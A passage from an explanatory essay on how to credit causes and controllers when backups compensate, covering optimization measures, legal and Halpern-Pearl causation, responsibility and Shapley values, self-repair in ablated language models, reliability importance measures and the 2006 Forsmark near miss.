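The drop to zero at $r = 1$ is hard to accept, because the mouse behaves exactly as it did before. In 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure of optimization to vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities, and MEG does not do so here. The third row is also a little suspicious, because a $\beta$ of 693 describes a mouse a thousand times more sensitive to small differences in reward than the mouse in the first row. A more natural explanation is that the mouse doesn't know about the deliveries, but MEG doesn't take its beliefs into account.

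Backups that cover only some mistakes can lower the score without reducing it to zero. Suppose there are four tunnels with cheese at the end of one, and the mouse can see which. If it always picks that tunnel, it scores $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If someone always brings cheese to mice that choose one particular wrong tunnel, two tunnels are equally good. We can then no longer predict which of the two the mouse will choose by assuming it wants cheese, so the score falls to $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = 0.69$.

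MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares. With a larger goal, more kinds of behaviour succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

Measuring a step on the way to the cheese can give the mouse credit even when it has a perfect backup. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. For a mouse that always goes the right way and has a perfect backup, "the mouse has cheese" gives zero, while "the mouse reached the cheese by itself" gives 0.69. But if any goal is allowed, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets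 the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, which is the same difficulty as with the stone on the beach.

### Springs and thin walls

Many things that nobody would call optimizers also respond to disturbance. A spring pulls back when someone stretches it. A room with thin walls returns to 20 degrees by itself on a 20-degree day. If it loses 1% of the temperature difference at each step, Bostock's measure gives the walls 10.05, the same as a thermostat. Similarly, MEG gives a spring the same score as the mouse, 0.69, if we treat the spring as choosing to pull left or right, because it always chooses the direction that returns it to its resting length.

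Kennaway excludes such cases by requiring a controller to draw on a source of energy, which rules out a nail that holds something in place. The simulations also suggest testing a system with a steady push. A ball in a bowl settles some distance from the bottom, and both this distance and the force pulling it back are proportional to the push. Kennaway's controller instead keeps increasing its output until the error is gone.

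Not every controller works like that. The thermostat that supplies 1% of the gap at each step behaves like the ball. Its heat is always proportional to the gap, so in a steady draught that cools the room by 0.01 degrees per step, it settles 1 degree below its set point. The test separates Kennaway's kind of controller from a spring, but it wrongly groups many ordinary thermostats with the spring.

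The test in *Discovering Agents* doesn't separate thermostats from springs. It excludes both when they are considered on their own. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and the room keeps getting colder. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, and for the same reason they don't count a trained AI system as an agent if its policy no longer changes, although they do count the training process that produced it. A thermostat passes if we include its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the wiring, but a door spring then passes too, since its manufacturer would have made it stiffer for a heavier door.

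Powers's procedure deals with the problem better. If an iron rod is holding up the statue, Powers concludes that the experimenter's prediction was wrong because it left out the rod. Only resistance beyond what the passive parts explain is a sign of control. A real controller also has a sensor that one can block without disabling the rest. A thermostat with a covered sensor can still run its heater, but it no longer responds to the room. A spring has no separate sensor, so the only way to stop it from responding to a stretch is to unhook it, and then it can't pull at all.

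The distinction also applies to mechanical and biological systems. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and closes a valve. Holding the float down stops it from sensing the water level, so the water keeps running even though the valve still works. *Living Control Systems* describes the knee jerk as a case of control. The doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to resist. If an injury cuts the sensory nerve from that muscle, the muscle can still contract, but it no longer responds to the hammer.

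## Testing a controller with its backups switched off

Covering a sensor shows whether a thermostat responds to the room, but not whether that thermostat kept the room warm, which the owner may also want to know. Defenders of the fourth answer think people have run the removal test in too few settings. They would run it both with the backup on and with it off, because removing the first thermostat changes little while the backup is working, but leaves the room 10 degrees too cold if someone switches the backup off first.

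The defenders then have to say which settings count, and why a setting that never occurred should matter to what happened. Courts have long faced a version of this problem when two people do the same damage at the same time.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire is a cause. In *Causation in Tort Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (1985) proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. To apply it, we list actual conditions that were together enough to produce the result, leaving out any condition if the others on the list would have been enough without it. Everything on such a list is a cause.

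One list for the house contains the first fire, oxygen, a suitable wind, fuel along the way and a house to burn. Without the first fire, the rest of the list no longer guarantees the damage, so the first fire is a cause. Another list contains the second fire instead, which makes that a cause too. (H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already developed a largely identical test, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Most scholars think Wright improved on it, as Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law*.)

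The verdict changes if the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain in *Causation* that the list for the second fire is then incomplete, because no house was left to burn.

The test gives sensible answers for both thermostat rooms if "warm" means within a hundredth of a degree of the set point. With an active backup, one complete list contains the first thermostat, a power supply and closed windows, and another has the second thermostat instead of the first, so both thermostats are causes. With a standby backup, the backup's list must include a signal that the first thermostat has failed. There was no such signal, so only the first thermostat is a cause.

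Only someone who knows how each device produces heat can apply the test. A sound standby guarantees a warm room whatever the first thermostat does, so "sound standby, power, closed windows" might already seem to be a sufficient set. Wright and Puppe would answer, fairly, that a set counts only if the process by which its members produce the result was completed. The standby warms a room by switching on, and it never switched on.

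Checking whether the rest of a list of conditions would have been enough is a kind of removal test. We remove the condition from the list instead of the room, and the backup can't make up for it because the backup isn't on the list. Wright and Puppe wouldn't call this a repaired counterfactual test, because they think the question is which laws of nature the actual conditions fulfilled, and that imagining a world without the first fire distracts from it.

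They also separate causation from the question of whether the victim would have suffered the same harm anyway. In law, the answer can limit what a defendant has to pay for, even if the defendant caused the harm. The same distinction applies to the first thermostat in the standby room, which heated the room even though the owner would have been no worse off without it.

### Freezing the idle backup

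The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized the idea of testing in other settings. They start with a *causal model*, a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. We intervene on a variable by deleting its equation and setting its value directly.

For the standby room, let $A = 1$ if the first thermostat works and $B = 1$ if the backup works. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be 1 if the first thermostat and the backup, respectively, are heating, and let $R = 1$ if the room ends up warm. The equations are

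$$H_A = A, \qquad H_B = B \text{ and not } H_A, \qquad R = H_A \text{ or } H_B.$$

Both thermostats work, so the first one heats ($H_A = 1$), the backup stays idle ($H_B = 0$) and the room is warm ($R = 1$).

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, lets us give other variables new values, within limits. For example, we can switch the backup off by setting $B = 0$, and the room's warmth then depends on the first thermostat. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows less. We may *freeze* other variables at the values they actually had, but not change them. Under this modified definition, some event or combination of events is a cause of an outcome if

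1. the events and the outcome all happened,
2. with some set of other variables (possibly none) frozen at their actual values, changing the events would have prevented the outcome, and
3. no smaller part of the combination meets these two conditions.

In the standby room, we can freeze $H_B$ at 0, so that the backup stays idle, and then set $A = 0$. Neither device heats and the room gets cold, so the working thermostat is a cause. The backup is not a cause, because if we set $B = 0$, the working thermostat keeps heating whichever variables we freeze.

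For the room with an active backup, the simplest model is $R = A \text{ or } B$. Setting either $A$ or $B$ to 0 leaves the room warm because the other is still 1. The room gets cold only if both change, so the two thermostats are jointly a cause, and each by itself is what Halpern calls *part* of a cause. Halpern suggests this may be an advantage of the definition, because it distinguishes cases where either cause is enough from cases where both are needed. If the room needs both thermostats, each one is a cause by itself.

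(The definition covers only models without loops, although a thermostat is part of a loop, since the temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature. The equations above avoid this by describing the whole winter at once. A more detailed model would need separate variables for each time step.)

Whether each thermostat in the active pair counts as a cause by itself depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose the model records the heat from each device, and both thermostats act on the same reading, so each supplies 5 of the 10 degrees. If we hold the second heater's output at 5 degrees and remove the first thermostat, the room ends up 5 degrees too cold. Each thermostat is therefore a cause by itself in this model.

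Halpern describes the same effect for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match start together. Adding variables for how the fire came about turns the lightning and the match from parts of a cause into separate full causes. Halpern defends this by arguing that someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it.

Freezing the other heater's output also gives a number for each thermostat. Each thermostat in the active pair gets 5 degrees, while the working thermostat gets 10 and its standby gets 0. These are the amounts of heat they delivered, which seems the natural way to divide the credit. But a heater stuck at the same output would also get 10 degrees. Testing with the backups frozen or switched off keeps us from overlooking a controller that did the work, but it doesn't show that whatever did the work was a controller, so a bottle cap still passes the test.

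### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is a matter of yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number, based on the original definition. Let $k$ be the smallest number of changes we must make to other variables before the outcome depends on the part in question. Then

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or zero if the part is not a cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has responsibility 1.

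If any one of $n$ active controllers is enough, the outcome depends on a given controller only once we switch off the other $n - 1$, so each has responsibility $1/n$. More generally, if it takes $m$ of the $n$ controllers, each has responsibility $1/(n-m+1)$. Suppose either of two active thermostats can meet a target of a hundredth of a degree alone, but a target of a ten-thousandth requires both. Each then has responsibility 1/2 for the first target and 1 for the second.

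These numbers are not shares of a total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have responsibilities that add up to 6. What the numbers measure is closer to how fragile the result is, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to assess fault tolerance. If each part has a responsibility of 1/3, for example, the system survives any two failures. (Reliability engineers have their own measures of a part's importance.)

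In the standby room, the idle backup gets 0. The working thermostat gets 1 if we allow a case where it is removed and the backup stays idle even though nothing is wrong with it. Chockler and Halpern point out that such a case may be unreasonable, since it contradicts what we know about the backup. If we rule that case out, we have to switch the backup off, which counts as one change, and the working thermostat gets 1/2.

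Someone unsure whether the backup would work can average the first thermostat's responsibility over both possibilities. If an active backup has a 90% chance of working, the expected responsibility is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of *blame* when the probabilities are those a person holds before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

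There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in this way. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment on groups playing a counting game, in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did. This result supports the measure as an account of how people divide responsibility, which is a separate question from whether a thermostat is optimizing.

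### Sharing out the 11 bits

To divide a total among several parts, people often use the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. Imagine that the parts join one at a time, and note how much each adds when it joins. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining:

$$\text{share of part } i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{earlier parts with } i) - v(\text{earlier parts}) \big].$$

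Here $v$ is the result that a given set of parts achieves by itself, and $n!$ is the number of orders.

For the two tidying robots, suppose that either one secures the full 11 bits.

| Order of joining | First robot adds | Second robot adds |
|---|---|---|
| First robot, then second | 11 | 0 |
| Second robot, then first | 0 | 11 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With two robots, the calculation averages the results of two removal tests, one with the other robot present, which gives 0, and one with it absent, which gives 11. The Effective Altruism Forum page *Shapley values* lists some attractive properties of the method: the shares add up to the total, parts that contribute the same amount get the same credit, and the order in which the parts actually joined doesn't matter.

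The next table applies all these measures to the thermostats. The yes-or-no tests and the degree of responsibility use a target of a hundredth of a degree.

| Measure | Each of two active thermostats | Working thermostat with a standby | Idle standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.0004 degrees | 0 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Wright's test | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern's modified definition, simplest model | Part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
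| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 or 1/2 | 0 |
| Removal with the other heater's output frozen | 5 degrees | 10 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Shapley value | 5 degrees | 5 degrees | 5 degrees |

The last row shows a serious weakness of the Shapley value. The standby gets as much credit as the thermostat that heated the room all winter, because the value depends only on what each set of parts *would* achieve, and either thermostat alone would have warmed the room.

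The Go player does even worse. The side wins 60% of the time with the player alone, 99% with Shin Jinseo alone, and 60% with both, because Shin only watches when the player is there. The player adds 0.60 by joining first and −0.39 by joining second, for an average of 0.105. Shin adds 0.99 by joining first and nothing by joining second, for an average of 0.495. Shin therefore gets almost five times as much credit as the player.

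Duplicates also reduce each other's shares. If the owner has ten robots, any of which would tidy the room, each gets 1.1 bits. The ordinary removal test reduces their credit much more, but a robot's share still falls when its owner buys another one. The share also doesn't show whether a robot is replaceable. Two robots that could each tidy the room alone get 5.5 bits each, but so do two robots that can only tidy it together, because each adds 0 bits by joining first and 11 by joining second.

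A part can also get a large share without controlling anything. Suppose both robots depend on the same charger. In four of the six possible orders, the charger comes after at least one robot and completes the working system. It therefore gets two-thirds of the 11 bits, or 7.3, while each robot gets 1.8.

People who try to measure the impact of charitable donations have argued about the same choice. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019), who admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", criticizes the usual method of comparing the world with and without a donor. If a project saves ten lives and needs two donors, that method credits each with all ten, or twenty in total. If either donor would have paid for the whole project alone, it credits neither with any. The Shapley value credits each with five lives in both cases.

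Critics reply that a fair division of credit can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a donor has $5,000 and can fund either a project that saves three lives or one that saves one. Someone else is 99.9% certain to fund the larger project anyway, and nobody else will fund the smaller one. The larger project has the higher Shapley value, about 1.5 lives to 1. But if the donor funds the smaller one, the expected total is almost four lives saved instead of three. The donor should therefore use the ordinary removal test, like the owner who wants to sell a robot. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a prize after the work is done.

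### Removing parts of a language model

Researchers can freeze or remove (*ablate*) any part of a language model and repeat the same run exactly, which is rarely possible with a house or an animal. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warns that these tests miss some causes when any one of several would have been enough to produce the effect.

In an early study, *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how large this problem can be. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced for other prompts, then measured the change in the *logit*, or raw score, of the word that had originally scored highest.

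They compared two versions of this change. The *direct effect* is the change when every other part keeps its original output, so that only the layer's own contribution to the final score is missing. The *total effect* is the change when later layers can respond to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage in one layer can spread to others.

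Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with changes in later layers restoring about 70% of the lost score. If ablating one of these middle layers directly removed 1 point, an ordinary removal test would show a loss of only about 0.3. Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers of another type that normally lower the favoured word's score and now lowered it less.

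McGrath and colleagues asked which part was responsible for the model's answer, the layer that normally contributes to it or the later layers that compensate after an ablation. They suggested that Halpern's work on causation might help. Under his modified definition, we can freeze the later layers at their original outputs, as we froze the idle thermostat. The layer that normally contributes then counts as a cause if ablating it changes the answer. The direct effect measures how much that layer contributed.

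Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation across several model families and sizes, on ordinary text as well as narrow tasks. It was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes restored more than the ablation had removed.

In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured how much GPT-2-small depends on particular backup heads in the test with Mary and John. Ablating the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, while the eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also kept those eight heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by another 0.57. The ordinary removal test had therefore hidden about two-thirds of the total loss of 0.85.

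This is good evidence for backups in one well-studied case, but the evidence from other tasks is weaker. In twelve further tests, the heads whose importance grew most after an ablation tended only weakly to be the ones that repaired the damage (average rank correlation 0.12).

An apparent backup may also have been active all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes how to check this by weakening a component's signal in steps instead of removing it. A true backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, then switch on. A part that always opposes the signal, like the air conditioner in a heated room, should reduce its opposition in proportion as the signal weakens.

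In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 candidate parts responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The responses were close to linear in signal strength. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. This rules out a sudden switch in most of these parts, but not a gentle curve. The researchers had chosen candidates linked to words for truth or falsity, so the sample was not random.

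A compensating part can be switched off or frozen at its normal output. For a standby heater that is normally idle, these are the same thing. But if the part is an air conditioner that normally runs, switching it off warms the room, which again hides the loss of the heater. Freezing it shows the heater's full contribution.

How much a model compensates also depends on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence, until the direct loss was 0.5 logits.

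| | Smallest model (410 million parameters) | Largest model (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compensation | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss in the final output | −0.05 | 0.38 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that helped the right answer slightly improved the model's performance. An ordinary removal test would classify these heads as harmful, the same mistake it makes about the Go player.

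This is partly because smaller models have stronger opposing heads. In the smallest Pythia model, these heads lowered the preference for the right name by about 1.1 logits in normal use, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so there was more opposition that could weaken. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family of models, but they tested only one kind of task, and even their largest model is small by the standards of 2026.

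### Who chooses the settings?

The main objection to this whole approach is that somebody has to choose which settings count, and the choice can decide the result.

If we are too free in choosing which setting to consider, almost anything can become a cause. Suppose one person loads a gun for an accomplice, who doesn't fire it, and a third person shoots the prisoner with another gun. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the prisoner's death, because the death depends on it in a setting where the accomplice fires and the third person doesn't. Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005 to block this case, but other problem cases remained. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that equations alone were not enough and added a theory of what is normal to allow far-fetched settings to be excluded.

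The modified definition of 2015 avoids many of these problems by letting us freeze variables only at their actual values. But its verdicts still depend on which variables we choose. Suppose a model of the two active thermostats has an extra variable for "the second thermostat heats the room alone", and the room is warm if this variable is true or the first thermostat works. The variable is actually false, since both are heating. If we hold it at false and remove the first thermostat, the room gets cold. The first thermostat therefore counts as a cause of the warmth, while the second is not even part of one.

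Halpern defends this kind of result too, because such a model suits someone who wants to know only whether the first device was responsible. But the result is hard to accept for two identical thermostats that delivered the same heat. Their verdicts differ only because the model represents them differently.

Even freezing a variable at its actual value can create a strange situation. Suppose a room would stay at 20 degrees by itself. A heater comes on, and an air conditioner responds by removing exactly the extra heat. If we freeze the air conditioner at that output and take the heater away, the room gets too cold. The heater therefore counts as a cause of the room being at 20 degrees, although it only added heat that the air conditioner removed.

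Halpern discusses a case with this structure, in which an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only because a bodyguard has already put in an antidote. No version of the definition handles this case on its own, so Halpern again appeals to normality. It would be abnormal for the assassin to add the poison if there were no antidote, or for the air conditioner to keep cooling a room that nobody was heating.

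But it is also abnormal for a sound backup to stay idle after the first thermostat is removed. If we exclude that setting, the modified definition has no other in which to test the working thermostat, so the thermostat no longer counts as a cause by itself. Backups do sometimes fail to start, but air conditioners also sometimes get stuck, so this doesn't separate the two cases.

The defenders' best reply is that the ordinary removal test also relies on a chosen setting, the one where every backup works. We can report the results in every setting to avoid favouring one. Two thermostats have only four combinations of present and absent, and people who disagree about responsibility or Shapley values can still agree on the temperature in each. They disagree only about how to summarize the four results, and different summaries suit different purposes.

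This works for small systems, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2-small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A good causal model does not always provide a shortcut. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore have to test a few combinations and guess where the backups are.

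## Engineered backups: how small the difference is

Engineers who build safety systems know where the backups are because they put them there. They also know roughly how often each part fails, so they can work out how much difference removing a backed-up part makes, though the answer depends on the scale.

Suppose two thermostats each have a 0.01 chance of failing during a winter, independently, and either can keep the room warm alone. The room goes cold only if both fail, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Removing one thermostat lowers the chance of a warm room from 0.9999 to 0.99, a difference of only 0.0099. But it multiplies the chance of a cold room by 100, an increase of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. If one thermostat were removed from each of a million such rooms, about 10,000 would go cold each winter instead of 100.

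Yudkowsky's score, which uses the chance of *success* without the part, would be only 0.0145 bits.

Measuring the chance of failure in bits has another advantage. Removing both thermostats makes a cold room certain, which multiplies the risk by 10,000, or 13.3 bits. This is exactly the sum of the two single removals, whereas in degrees the single removals added up to almost nothing. So if backups are independent, "removal changes little" is true on one scale and false on another. (A backup that never fails is still a problem, because the risk is then zero with or without the first thermostat, and the ratio is undefined.)

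### Three measures of importance

Safety engineers have standard measures for both scales. *Birnbaum importance* is how fast the reliability $R$ of the whole system changes with the reliability $p_i$ of one part. If parts fail independently, it equals the difference between the system's reliability when the part works and when it has failed:

$$I_B = \frac{\partial R}{\partial p_i} = R(\text{part } i \text{ works}) - R(\text{part } i \text{ has failed}).$$

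For the pair, this is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, the chance that the other thermostat has failed and the room depends on this one. It is slightly more than 0.0099 because it compares a failed thermostat with one that certainly works, rather than with one that works 99% of the time.

*Risk achievement worth* is a ratio:

$$\text{risk achievement worth} = \frac{\text{risk with the part out}}{\text{normal risk}}.$$

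In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983), Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommended it for deciding which parts most need maintenance to stay reliable. They proposed a companion measure, *risk reduction worth*, for deciding which parts to improve, based on how far the risk would fall if a part were perfect.

*Fussell–Vesely importance* is the share of the total risk that comes from combinations of failures that include the part. (Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that authors don't always define these measures in the same way.)

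| | Two thermostats | Three thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cold room | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance with one removed | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Birnbaum importance of each | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Risk achievement worth of each | 100 | 100 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance of each | 1 | 1 |

Adding a third thermostat divides each one's Birnbaum importance by 100 but doesn't change its risk achievement worth. If $n$ independent thermostats each fail with probability $q$, the risk achievement worth of each is $q^{n-1}/q^n = 1/q$, so a thermostat with twenty backups would still score 100. The Fussell–Vesely importance is 1 in both columns because the room can't go cold unless every thermostat fails.

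The last two measures also depend on what else can go wrong. Suppose the pair shares a fuse that blows in one winter in 1,000, which raises the total risk to about 0.0011. Each thermostat's risk achievement worth falls from 100 to 10, and its Fussell–Vesely importance falls from 1 to 0.09, although the thermostats haven't changed. The fuse, which controls nothing, scores 909 and 0.91 on the same two measures.

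### How regulators use the scores

US nuclear plants have to meet extra requirements for equipment that is important to safety, which the Federal Register (2004) refers to as "special treatment". Importance measures help to decide which parts need it. In draft guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, or NEI, which represents the US nuclear industry, a part is a candidate for the safety-significant category if it exceeds any of these limits:

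- a total Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.005
- a risk achievement worth of 2 for the part alone
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a group of parts that includes it and fails from a common cause.

The guidance gives an example with three valves. If valve A alone fails to open, the risk rises by a factor of 1.7, which is below the limit. If all three fail together, it rises by a factor of 54. Valve A qualifies on two grounds, the factor for joint failure and its total Fussell–Vesely importance of about 0.011, but a test that removed only valve A would have missed it.

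Even when a part falls below all the limits, analysts repeat the calculation with higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure, and a panel of experts reviews the result. If the part still ranks low but the regulations class it as safety-related, the analysts have to explain why. One reason the guidance suggests is "excess redundancy".

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the regulator, criticized these measures in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). It warned that a group of parts can matter even if no single member does, found the choice of limits partly arbitrary, and noted that nobody knew how the limits related to the actual risk of core damage. Some plant operators instead looked for *success paths*, combinations of working parts that are enough to prevent an accident. These resemble Wright's sufficient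 sets, and the committee thought the approach might have advantages for layered safety.

Measures based on a part's share of the total risk can also overlook rare but severe failures. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed one set of proposed criteria and found that some flooding hazards would rank low even though the chance of core damage in such a flood was above 1 in 1,000.

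### When both fail together

So far, apart from the fuse, the thermostats have failed independently, but real backups often don't. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

Suppose each thermostat still fails with probability 0.01, but 10% of its failures come from something that disables both, such as a power surge. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.001, and each thermostat has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The pair fails with probability

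$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108,$$

almost eleven times the figure for independent thermostats. A third thermostat exposed to the same surges lowers this only to $0.001 + 0.009^3$, or about 0.00100. With independent failures it would have cut the risk by 99%, but here it cuts it by 7%.

The next table shows how much each removal multiplies the risk, with the same figure in bits.

| | Independent failures | 10% shared failures |
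|---|---|---|
| One of two removed | 100 (6.6 bits) | 9.3 (3.2 bits) |
| One of three removed | 100 (6.6 bits) | 1.08 (0.11 bits) |
| All three removed | 1,000,000 (19.9 bits) | 1,000 (10.0 bits) |

With shared failures, removing each of the three thermostats alone loses a total of only 0.33 bits, while removing all three together loses 10 bits. Changing the scale makes a test that removes one part at a time work for independent backups, but not when shared failures dominate the risk. In that case, each thermostat again looks almost useless by itself.

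Such a test also makes the backup look more dependable than it is. If an experimenter unplugs the first thermostat, the second fails in 1% of winters. But in winters when the first one fails on its own account, the second fails too in 10.8% of cases (0.00108/0.01), because whatever broke the first may have broken both. Unplugging a device doesn't reproduce the surge that would have destroyed it. To find a shared weakness, the experimenter has to test the possible causes, for example by applying a surge to both thermostats. (This is another choice of setting that can decide the result.)

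Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, report that in groups of two components at US nuclear plants, about 2% of failure events disable both on average. Under extreme environmental stress, such as debris entering a plant's water intake, the figure is about 22%. With those shares, the pair of thermostats would fail roughly 5 and 36 times as often, respectively, as an independent pair. Wishart and colleagues argue that engineers should treat failures under extreme stress as consequences of the event that caused the stress, not as random failures.

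### The near miss at Forsmark

On 25 July 2006, reactor 1 at Forsmark in Sweden was running at full power. It had four separate emergency power systems, A to D, any two of which could supply what the plant needed. Each had a diesel generator and a battery-backed unit meant to provide power without interruption. A single mistake outside the plant disabled two of the four. KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, describes what happened:

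1. At 13:20, an error during maintenance work caused a short circuit in the switchyard that connected the plant to the main grid.
2. The plant disconnected from the grid, and the voltage inside it dropped and then jumped to about 120% of normal.
3. The surge shut down the battery-backed units in systems A and B. Those in C and D kept working.
4. A protective device on the generators should have let the plant switch smoothly to a second outside power line. It didn't work properly, so the plant needed its diesels.
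5. All four diesels started, but those in A and B couldn't deliver any power, because connecting each one required power from the battery-backed unit in the same system.
6. The control room lost many of its displays. Steam left the reactor through relief valves faster than the two remaining emergency pumps could replace the water, and the level fell to 1.9 metres above the core.
7. After 22 minutes, the operators restored power to A and B by hand. After 45 minutes, they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

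The core stayed covered and cool, and no radioactive material escaped. But according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009), systems C and D survived "by pure chance", because of small random differences in their protective settings.

KSU reports an assessment by the plant's owner and the Swedish regulator that, even if all four had been lost, the operators would still have had time to restore power by hand and prevent a meltdown. If the second outside line had also been dead, they would have had to find another power source within 40 to 60 minutes, possibly with some damage to the fuel. Eight hours without power or any corrective action would very probably have melted the core.

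The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) explains that the plant's safety analysis had covered a loss of outside power together with the failure of *one* emergency system. This was in effect a removal test on one part at a time, and the plant passed because the other three systems were enough. The engineers would have found the flaw if they had switched off the battery-backed unit in system A and then tried to connect A's own diesel, watching that system instead of the whole plant.

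Investigators found several missed chances to prevent the event. Duchac and Noël report in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems* (2011) that neither the safety analyses of earlier modifications nor the periodic safety reviews had revealed the diesels' dependence on the battery-backed units. Engineers at a very similar plant had already removed the same dependence, but Forsmark's staff probably didn't know this. The protective device that failed in step 4 dated from 2005. It worked only if the three phases of the power supply were in the right order, and the tests after installation didn't detect that the order was wrong.

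*Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a report by the Swedish regulator SKI, also concluded that the company had not followed its own management system for technical changes and tests. SKI placed Forsmark under special supervision. Before allowing a restart, it required battery-backed units that could withstand 130% of normal voltage and diesel generators that could start and connect without those units.

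On the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7, Forsmark would have been level 1 if judged by the state of the reactor. According to an event report on the Laka Foundation's website, the common-cause failure justified raising it to level 2.

### How extra backups can lower safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make these facilities less secure, for three reasons.

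Sagan's first reason is that an extra component can create a fault that disables all of them. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he writes that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". For example, suppose each thermostat has a 0.01 chance of simply failing, and a further 0.001 chance of a short circuit that disables every thermostat in the room. The chance of a cold room is

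$$1 - 0.999^n(1 - 0.01^n)$$

with $n$ thermostats. It falls from 0.011 with one to 0.0021 with two, but rises to 0.0030 with three. By then, a third thermostat adds more short circuits than protection.

A removal test therefore gives each thermostat in the three-thermostat room a *negative* score, like the Go player's, even though the room is certain to be cold if all three are removed.

People can also relax because they expect someone else to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose two inspectors each catch 90% of faults when they work alone. If both stay as careful when they work together, they miss only 1%. If each relies on the other and catches only 60%, they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which is more than the 10% one careful inspector would miss. In a removal test, dismissing one inspector would improve safety, provided the other became careful again.

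Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. With 10% shared failures, a second thermostat cuts the risk of a cold room from 0.01 to 0.00108. Suppose the danger is frozen pipes in an empty house. If the owner trusts the pair enough to leave the house empty for ten winters instead of one, the expected number of winters with frozen pipes rises slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0108.

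In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms by simulating a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of them, including the shared fault. The simulation shows that the reasoning can work in a model, but not how often real guards or engineers make things worse.

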